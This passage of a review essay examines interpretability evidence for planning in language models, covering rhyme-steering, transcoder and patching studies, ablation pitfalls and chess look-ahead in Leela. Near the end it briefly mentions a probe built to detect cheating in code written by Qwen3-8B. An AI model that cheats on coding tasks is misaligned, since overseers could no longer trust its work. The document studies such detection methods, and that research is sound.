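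The 70 per cent figure comes from injection, which shows what the model can do with a representation that someone else supplies. Suppression is better evidence of what the model was already doing. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. Their method also gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their case studies as successes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some rhymes, but it doesn't measure how often.

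### What an open-weight replication could reproduce

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are private. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried the same procedure on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using transcoders published by others. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme word, such as one that ends "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for a word with a different rhyme, and measured that word's probability after intervening at each position.

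In one poem, the probability of "around" rose to 0.457 after an injection at the last position, but was about 0.00000005 after an injection at any other position. The effect was greatest at the last position in 95 (70 per cent) of the 136 combinations of poem and injected word tested in Gemma 2 2B. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of Anthropic's finding.

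Anthropic's figure of 70 per cent is the share of poems that ended in the injected word, whereas Jacopin's 70 per cent is the share of cases in which the last position had the largest effect, however small. The injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only 9 of the 136 cases, and the median probability was about seven in a billion. A second Gemma transcoder, which had six times as many features, gave similar results, and the injected word reached 0.1 in 16 of 264 cases.

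The position of the effect matters even more. Anthropic's effect appeared at the line break, several words before the rhyme, while Jacopin's appeared immediately before the rhyme word. Jacopin had also chosen features whose output directions resemble the embedding of an English word. Adding such a direction just before the model picks a word should raise that word's score whether or not the model plans. The model also had no words left to write before the rhyme, so the experiment couldn't test whether it chooses earlier words to lead up to the ending.

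Jacopin corrected the claim in a July 2026 revision, which reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models and that only the dependence on a single position replicated. This agrees with the patching results for Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't count against Anthropic's result, since a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters may lack a mechanism that a more capable one has.

Jacopin also searched the larger Gemma transcoder, which has about 2.5 million features, for ones specific to programming or cooking. Every apparent match turned out to be a feature for an ordinary English word. For example, features for "ground" didn't distinguish ground beef from the ground floor. Suppression and injection can only test for plans that the available features can represent, so a negative result may be due to a gap in the transcoder's features rather than the absence of a plan in the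 model.

### A noun that determines the article before it

Hanna and Ameisen made the test easier to score by choosing sentences in which the planned word determines the correct form of an earlier word. For example, the model must write "an" before "accountant". They built three sets of such sentences and measured recall, which is how often the model chose a given form when the sentence required it. The table gives recall for the less common form because a model that always writes "a" would get most of the a/an sentences right without planning.

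| Choice | Example | Planned word | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "accountant" | Above 0.8 only with 14 billion parameters |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "1" | Perfect from 8 billion parameters |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "pulpo" | Never above 0.6 |

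The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". In the counting task, small models could often work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb that came before it, so they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

To find out whether the larger models used the noun, Hanna and Ameisen trained no new probes. They used existing transcoders, one for each layer. A transcoder takes the input *h* of a layer's feed-forward component, computes a list of feature strengths *z*, and reconstructs the component's output from them:

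*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

output ≈ *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

To change a feature, researchers edit *z* to get *z*′ and add *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*z*′ − *z*) to the component's real output. Whatever the transcoder failed to capture stays the same.

They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt ("is") and either raised the coming noun's score or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

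Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a". Hanna and Ameisen think the noun matters mainly when the model has to overcome its tendency to write "a". When they tried randomly chosen features instead, setting them to zero sometimes did harm too, but multiplying them never helped. The improvement from multiplying the original features is therefore more convincing evidence than the harm from setting them to zero.

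Strengthening the direction for "accountant" could also produce "an" without any intermediate step, if that direction happens to resemble the one that raises the score of "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features did harm as often as it helped. The planning features therefore seem to work largely by activating other features that promote "a" or "an".

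One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one unit, so that writing "an" is the start of writing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the counting task shows the same pattern, and "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. This is a reasonable answer, but the plan still extends only one word beyond the next word. The main interventions also measured only effects on the article. The evidence for the noun comes from a separate experiment, in which steering with the planning features often made the model write the planned word.

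Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also responded to the multiplication. They had far fewer planning features active when they chose the wrong article than when they chose the right one, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The mid-sized models seem to have the mechanism but often fail to use it. Both the models and the method failed on the Spanish task, because there were too few planning features to intervene on.

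### Couplets in the same models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the end of the first line, retrieve the rhyme sound and use it to choose the last word.

To test for planning directly, they multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended on the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases. Without the intervention, the largest model rhymed in 60 per cent of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. By this measure the models plan ahead, since a representation at the end of the first line influences a word many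 tokens later.

Steering can change the intermediate words without making them suit the new rhyme. To test whether they do, Hanna and Ameisen took the second line written with steering and the one written without it, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the steered line's earlier words had suited the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from that line, but it was about equally likely to reach it from either. When they turned the steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases, even from the steered line.

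The largest models did show some preparation over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen injected such features while the models continued 100 children's stories, which have no rhyme to satisfy. The models often wrote the target word, and the larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase all at once, and the result depended heavily on how strong the injection was.

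### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues tested the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their two criteria, which are that the feature encodes a future token and that suppressing it changes the text leading up to that token. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Separate groups of features responded to the sound of the rhyme and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues suggest that these groups combined late to select "habit", a process they call improvisation.

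They then applied the procedure to 60 short programming problems that the same model solves. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features in each layer and 100 tokens, checking every feature at every position would take about 42 million tests per prompt, so they narrow the search in stages:

1. They find the features that explain the model's next token, keeping enough to recover at least 60 per cent of the model's original prediction.
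2. They keep the features that also encode some later token and group those that encode the same one, with about 50 in a typical group.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths, let the model continue, and check whether the later token disappears and the text before it changes.
4. For the groups that pass, they work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the later token.

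In one problem, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was active. Suppressing that feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead, and it never sorted the list. In another problem, the model computed a tetrahedral number from a formula containing (n+2). Suppressing a feature for "2" made the model write a recursive call instead of the formula, and the call failed the tests. In other programs, and even at neighbouring tokens in the same program, the model only improvised.

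These examples expose a weakness in the criterion. A program that begins differently will usually continue differently, so once suppression has changed the next token, the later changes may follow from the text alone. When the model starts a recursive call, the program no longer needs a "2", whether or not the model had planned to write one. To show planning, we would want evidence that the feature encouraged the opening bracket because a "2" was coming. We could separate the two effects by restoring the original bracket after the suppression and checking whether "2" still disappears.

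The location of the "2" feature is also a reason for doubt. Nainani and colleagues trace it to the first layer at the word "find" in the problem statement. Problems in this benchmark typically open with "Write a function to find", so the words that identify the task come later. These models can't pass information from later words to earlier ones, so a feature at "find" couldn't represent a choice of formula for tetrahedral numbers. The "sort" feature is a better candidate, since it appears in a later layer, after the model has read the whole problem.

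The untuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved the problems that involved improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning that the model already had. But the problems that involved planning may just be harder, which would also explain the gap.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues avoided transcoders so that they could test many models. They generated 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and set 20 aside for testing. They computed steering vectors from the other 85, using the same averaging method and multiplier (1.5) that Ma and Rui later used. They added each vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and chose the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. To measure forward planning, they compared how often the steered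 line ended on the new rhyme with how often the unsteered model rhymed correctly. The two rates were similar in most models.

Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by testing whether the earlier words in a line lead to its rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". To test a line like this, they removed the last word and asked the model to supply one without seeing the first line. With nothing to rhyme with, the model should write a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads to one. They estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared.

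All the models did better than chance. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up, plan implicitly, though the small ones do so more weakly.

In Gemma 2 9B, steering the "brick" couplet towards the sound of "rain" changed its ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Steering's effect was measured in four couplets by comparing the scores of the two continuations at the point where the steered and unsteered lines diverged. Transferring the output of just two attention heads from the steered run recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of that effect. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, so information about the rhyme was influencing words such as "sun" before the model reached the rhyme.

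The results of the test on missing last words have an alternative explanation. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or brightness, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "light" without any rhyme plan. Steering doesn't entirely remove this problem, because the steering vector averages over the meanings of the rhyme words as well as their sounds. A useful control would be to apply the same test to the model's prose continuations of the same first lines.

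Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. For each of two nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", they averaged activations at the question mark over questions that suggest that noun. Steering from "eye" to "heart" made all 23 models use "an" less and "a" more. But questions that elicit "eye" also elicit "an", so the steering vector may carry information about the article itself. Hanna and Ameisen designed their test with frozen features to detect this kind of direct effect on the article.

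### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Place of the change | What the earlier words must do | Conclusion for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Lead to the new word, judged from examples | The model plans in some poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Make the new rhyme easier to reach | The rhyme is present early, but the line rarely prepares for it |
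| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Wherever a candidate feature is active | Change in any way | The model improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word or line break | Lead to the rhyme more often than chance | All the models plan |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement, but Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen-3 and reached different conclusions. They also tested the earlier words differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose its last word, so the model could take the rhyme from the steered features whatever the line contained, and a helpful line would add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the model with only the second line to work from and made slight preparation easier to detect.

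"More often than chance" is also a low standard. A line that sets up its rhyme only in the last two or three words would meet it, and Hanna and Ameisen saw this local preparation in phrases like "in the night". The results are compatible if many models prepare slightly for a rhyme near the end of the line and few organise a whole line around it. Maar and colleagues' two heads fit this account because they contribute mainly towards the end of the second line.

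Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but usually in early layers, where it may change little more than the cue, as with Ma and Rui's swaps. Steering at the line break avoids some of this problem, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A change of rhyme alone can't distinguish a plan from a cue, so the claim that planning begins at 1 billion parameters depends on the evidence about intermediate words.

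Even at the line break, changing the rhyme sound changes the requirement that the line has to meet, whereas a plan would be a particular way of meeting it. Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to separating the two, because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". The first line and the required sound stayed the same, but the last word and the words leading to it changed together. If the model had carried only the sound forward, there would have been no "rabbit" to suppress. The word "carrot" probably helped to activate "rabbit", but a plan can start from a cue if the model then writes towards the planned word.

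Researchers could usefully run the same comparison in Gemma-3-27B, the open-weight model with the clearest evidence of using the line break. They would inject "light" in place of "night" at the line break and leave the first line unchanged. If the model then leads up to each word differently, the line break holds a choice of word. If only a change of rhyme sound has any effect, the line break probably holds a copy of the rhyme requirement.

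### Events in stories

Rhyme is an unusual task because the form fixes where the planned word must go. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a study from October 2026, looks for similar planning in stories, where no rule determines what happens next. Four open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories in response to "Write a long story". Another language model then marked 23,355 important events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. An event could have more than one label. Three human annotators checked 30 of the stories, and at least two of them accepted 91.9 per cent of the events.

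At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of later events. For at least the next four events, they did better than a predictor based on how common each type was. Compared with predictors trained only on embeddings of the story so far, the probes were clearly better for the next event in all four models, but not for any later event. Their success at longer distances may therefore come from cues already in the story, such as an unresolved quarrel that makes a later confrontation likely.

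The researchers steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the direction that a probe used to predict social events while the model wrote new stories. At the second-highest strength, the share of social events rose by 17.1 percentage points, and steering the opposite way reduced it by 24.4 points. A random direction also reduced the share, so the increase is better evidence that the effect is specific to the probe's direction. The highest strength had larger effects in both directions, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no events.

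The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though its activations predicted upcoming events better than those of any other model in the study. Steering in either direction reduced the share of social events at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated.

Even the successful OLMo experiment is a weaker test of planning than the couplet experiments. The researchers added the direction at the end of the prompt and at every token afterwards, which resembles a constant instruction to write about relationships. The experiment can't show that the model was planning a future event at a particular moment, or that earlier events prepared for it. A closer equivalent of the rabbit experiment would be to inject a specific development, such as a betrayal, at the end of one event and check whether the next few events set it up.

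## Why an intervention can succeed or fail for the wrong reason

Steering didn't control the events in Gemma-4-31B's stories, even though the model's activations predicted those events well. The model may not use that information, or the researchers may have changed it in the wrong way. Successful interventions are ambiguous too, because editing an activation can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

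### Inserting a representation and removing it

Inserting a representation tests sufficiency, removing it tests necessity, and the two tests are certain to agree only if one place in the model carries the information by itself. Suppose that a rhyme could depend on two places, A and B:

| How the model uses A and B | Insert a new rhyme at A | Remove the rhyme at A |
|---|---|---|
| It uses only A | The new rhyme appears | The rhyme is lost |
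| Either one is enough | The new rhyme may appear, if A outweighs B | The rhyme survives |
| It needs both | The new rhyme doesn't appear | The rhyme is lost |

Gemma-3-27B seems to belong in the middle row, because it still rhymed when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word alone or to the line break alone.

Neither test shows what a component does. If a component keeps the text grammatical, removing it would also destroy the rhyme, so losing the rhyme is little evidence that the component is specifically for rhyming unless the rest of the output stays intact.

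### What replaces the missing activation

An ablation replaces the value it removes with another, and the choice of replacement affects the result. For example, a component might output two numbers. The first is 10 for every couplet, and later layers need it to produce fluent text. The second is 6 when the first line ends in "-ight" and 4 when it ends in "-ear", and the two sounds are equally common. When the first line ends in "fright", the output is (10, 6).

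| Method | Replacement | Result for "fright" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | (10, 5) |
| Resampling ablation | The output for a randomly chosen prompt | (10, 4) or (10, 6) |
| Removing a direction | The same output with its part along (0, 1) deleted | (10, 0) |

Zero ablation deletes the rhyme information along with the constant that later layers need, so the text may break down for reasons unrelated to rhyme. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but no couplet ever produces a 5. Resampling always gives a realistic value, but half the time that value carries the other rhyme, which makes the test partly an insertion. Researchers therefore average over many draws. Removing a direction *v* of length 1 means computing

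*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

This leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged, but it sets the value along *v* to 0, which in this example is further from normal than any value mean ablation or resampling would produce.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model needs the information that probes find in it. They removed a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and measured the effect on its predictions. How well a conventional probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that this method only deletes information. It therefore tests whether a property is necessary for a prediction, but not whether it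 is sufficient.

To use amnesic probing on a couplet, we would remove whatever lets a probe predict "night" at the line break and see whether the second line changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) says that later work requires such a removal to be both complete and selective. These aims conflict because a new probe may still find "night" along another direction after we delete the first, so we have to keep deleting. Each deletion may also remove other information, such as that the poem is about darkness, and the second line could change because of that loss instead.

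### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Instead of swapping a whole activation, researchers often patch a single direction, in the hope of isolating one property. They give the base activation the source's value along *v* and leave the rest alone:

*h*′ = *h*<sub>base</sub> + (*v* · *h*<sub>source</sub> − *v* · *h*<sub>base</sub>)*v*

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching an activation along one direction can change the output through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the cue is "fright" and −1 when it is "fear", but no later computation reads it. The second sets the output but is 0 for every prompt. The base prompt's activation is (1, 0) and the source prompt's is (−1, 0). Replacing the base's component along *v* = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's gives (0,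 −1), which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

1. The base's value along *v* is 1/√2, and the source's is −1/√2.
2. The difference, source minus base, is −√2.
3. Multiplying *v* by −√2 gives (−1, −1).
4. Adding this to the base gives (0, −1).

The output has moved from 0 to −1. Patching in the opposite direction, from "fright" into "fear", gives (0, 1). The unedited model never used the cue coordinate, but the patch turned a difference in that coordinate into a change in the other coordinate. *v* therefore looks like the model's representation of the rhyme, because the output follows the source's cue in both directions.

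Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant, and they propose checks that detect the combination. One is to patch the whole activation, which here gives (−1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Another is to remove the disconnected part of *v* and patch along what remains, (0, 1). Both prompts have the value 0 along that direction, so the patch changes nothing.

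They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can complete it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal the position of the repeated name, and to later heads that copy the other name. They had found no significant role for the feed-forward component of layer 8. This component has 3,072 internal numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect anything later.

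Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside this component, and another in the model's full activation after layer 8, to make GPT-2 choose the wrong name. They measured the model's preference for the right name as that name's score minus the wrong name's score, and calculated how much each patch reduced it. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

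| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward component | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole feed-forward component | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the full activation | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part the copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

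The direction in the full activation passes both checks, and the one in the feed-forward component fails both. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the component's weights with random numbers. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar finding by Méloux and colleagues that interpretability methods produced spurious explanations of random networks.

In Ma and Rui's experiment, swapping the entire activation at the line break redirected Gemma-3-27B's rhymes at least as often as swapping five attention heads. Their result therefore passes the whole-activation check, since a pathway that works only under a partial patch can't explain the effect of the full swap.

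### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading patch an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop the training method that found these directions, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a useful representation should avoid those directions.

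Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction would lead researchers to reject directions that a model does use. They use a tiny network from the original paper as an example. The network copies its input *x* to its output by computing (*x*, 0, *x*), then adding twice the second coordinate to the third. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the third coordinate gives 5, as it should. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the output was only 1.8.

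That figure depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but the part that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Rescaling it to (0, 2, 1)/√5 brings the output back to 5, so the check doesn't reject the third coordinate. This weakens the case made by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who say that rescaling would strengthen it. The check still doesn't help in this network, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. Only one direction here can affect the output, and removing the disconnected part leaves that same direction in both cases. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction as artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the two roles.

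The objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward component changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as finding nothing. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent in the model's preference for it, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the answer used to train it.

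The two groups agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the name experiment and concluded that the feed-forward components carry hardly any information about the names' positions. Researchers looking for plans likewise have to establish whether the unedited model uses the direction they patch, because a successful patch doesn't show that it does.

### How an ablation can miss a mechanism

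An ablated component can look unimportant because backup components take over its function, as McGrath and colleagues found in large models (2023, cited in Makelov and colleagues). GPT-2 Small also has backup heads for copying names. Researchers can reveal the ablated component's direct contribution by holding later components at their normal values, which prevents them from compensating. Hanna and Ameisen similarly froze features to isolate a direct effect. Researchers can also ablate the component and its suspected backups together.

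Information can also be spread over many components. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, patching a direction in the combined output of the attention heads produced the intended name in about 48 per cent of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues then trained a separate direction for each head, and none of these ever produced the intended name. Head 6, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, succeeded in less than 20 per cent of cases even when combined with head 10. As with Ma and Rui's count of finished rhymes, the zeros may hide small contributions from single heads.

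A plan could be spread over several positions in the same way. Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the name signal was spread out by training one direction across the joined activations of the 16 tokens before the last. The intervention succeeded in only 3 per cent of cases, so the signal wasn't spread across those tokens. Nobody has reported the equivalent test for couplets. Ma and Rui patched the line break and each of the three words after it separately, so they could have missed a plan that all four positions share. Patching the four together, while leaving "fright" unchanged, would test for a shared plan.

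Removing more of a mechanism can have less effect than removing part of it. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing 96 features changed 31 per cent of a model's answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10 per cent, because the other 30 pushed the answer the opposite way. A researcher who tested only the full set would have underestimated the role of the first 96.

### When the best-aligned features have little effect

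The same study examined why a good probe can be a poor guide to what controls behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to judge them incorrectly, with "True" or "False" as its answer. A linear probe on layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then split the activation into 16,384 features with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways:

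- by how closely a feature's direction *d<sub>i</sub>* aligns with the probe's direction *w*, measured by |*w* · *d<sub>i</sub>*|
- by how much a small change in the feature's strength would alter the difference between the scores of "True" and "False", which is the feature's gradient

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation.

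| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and by how active they are | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Intervening on the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's output more than three times as much as intervening on those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment with the probe doesn't measure whether a feature is active on these prompts, and a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

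The title *Decodability is Not Causality* overstates the result, because removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers. A researcher who removed only the 16 best-aligned features would have seen about a third of that effect. The difference between feature sets was also smaller on held-out statements, where removing 28 features high in both rankings changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing 28 features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5 per cent.

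Tiwari and colleagues checked for general damage. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and removing the 16 features high in both rankings took away only 5.7 per cent of the activation's length. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, which they treat as a sign of genuine causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the imbalance is much smaller when measured as a rate, with 12 per cent of the "True" answers and 4 per cent of the "False" ones changing.

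A general bias could also produce this pattern. Subtracting a feature's whole contribution is a zero ablation. If the removed features add roughly the same amount to the score of "True" on every prompt, removing them would push borderline answers towards "False" even if the features held no information about the particular statement. Replacing the features with their average values would keep that constant amount and test whether their variation between prompts matters.

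A feature ablation can also fail because the features don't contain the signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried this on a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the signal the probe used. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations. They see this as a reason to check the reconstruction before drawing any causal conclusion.

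### Six controls for one intervention

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared one ablation with an unusually wide range of controls. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that a symbolic solver certified as irrelevant to the answer. In one family, the correct torque is 6.928 newton-metres, and the problem also mentions the torque of a separate wrench. When the wrench's torque changed from 3.5 to 6.9, the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer fell by 10.03, a drop in probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

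Let *S* be the largest such fall within a family. For 20 families with large falls, Mishra and colleagues removed the contribution of four attention heads in layer 16 and measured

recovery = (*S*<sub>before</sub> − *S*<sub>after</sub>) / *S*<sub>before</sub>

A recovery of 1 means the irrelevant detail no longer lowers the model's confidence. The average recovery was 1.870, and one of the four heads produced almost all of it. The table shows the result of each control and how many times larger the main effect was.

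| Control | Result | Main effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty random changes of equal size in the same place | 0.021 | 89 times |
| The same ablation in another layer | 0.374 | 5.0 times |
| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 | Control had no effect |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 | 4.6 times |
| Activations from a family with an irrelevant detail that doesn't disturb the model | 0.590 | 3.2 times |
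| Accuracy on 40 other families, to detect damage | From 0.700 to 0.713 | Not comparable |

The main effect was about ninety times that of random changes, but only three to five times that of the other layer and two of the three donors. The first ratio is large mainly because random changes do so little. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues put the typical cosine similarity at about 0.03 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. Nearly any intervention on something the model computes will therefore have a larger effect than a random change of the same size. Comparing against a steering vector chosen to be perpendicular to the tested one has much the same weakness.

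Donor activations are a harder test because the model produced them while solving real problems. The donor whose irrelevant detail was harmless produced about a third of the main effect, so at least that much of the effect can't be specific to the families in which the detail disturbs the model. Mishra and colleagues attribute the remaining 68 per cent to sensitivity to the detail.

If the four heads only transmitted the influence of the irrelevant detail, removing them should give a recovery of about 1. The main figure is 1.870, which means the effect reversed and the model is more confident with the distracting value than with the original one. Removing the heads must therefore have done something more. Mishra and colleagues don't say what value replaced the heads' output, so we can't tell whether a zero or some other unusual value caused the excess. Limiting each family's recovery to 1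 doesn't explain the excess, but only hides it by bringing the average to 0.969.

They conclude that the heads are necessary for the behaviour and that the probe's direction is only partly sufficient. The probe predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of 30 stable families, at twice the probe's scale, pushed only 37 per cent of them over the threshold for sensitivity. Inserting activations from sensitive families into stable ones raised *S* by at least 0.3 in 86 of 100 pairs, so the activations contain more of what causes the behaviour than the probe's direction does. The same ablation had no reliable effect in the Llama and DeepSeek models they tested. The experiment also concerns an input cue rather than a plan, because the heads affect how strongly the model responds to an irrelevant number in the prompt.

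In the feature ablations of Tiwari and colleagues, the apparent effect also depends on the control. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 15 times as many answers as removing random features, but only twice as many as removing the features closest to the probe. Removing the random features barely changed the model's output probabilities, so most of them were probably inactive on these prompts, and comparing against them shows little about whether the chosen features matter more than other active ones.

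A useful control changes the activation by a similar amount and targets something the model really represents, differing only in that it doesn't target the information in question. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As a control, researchers could suppress an equally active feature at the line break that encodes another part of the scene, such as "carrot". If the line still ended in "rabbit", it would be much harder to attribute the effect of suppressing "rabbit" to general damage.

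## Checking the method on systems whose correct plan is known

Negative controls, such as random vectors and unrelated activations, show whether an effect can appear without a plan. Positive controls, like those in Sion's maze study, check that a method can find something known to be there. For example, when Nainani and colleagues found no planning features in Gemma-2-2B's couplet, a positive control could have helped to show whether the model had improvised or their procedure had missed a plan.

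Games and path-finding tasks are close to positive controls, because their rules determine which future moves make sense. A chess puzzle with a single winning line has a known correct plan, which researchers can compare with what they decode from a network. But the network might play the right move without forming this plan, because the position resembles others from training. Studies of games therefore also have to rule out cues.

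### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine uses a separate search program to explore future positions, but they examined only the policy network, which takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each activation therefore belongs to a square, so the natural place to look for a future move is the square where the piece will land.

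In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activation at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, to exclude puzzles that simple patterns could solve. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained. They then made an altered copy of each position for activation patching:

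1. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing one pawn, or moving one other piece.
2. They kept the candidates in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent.
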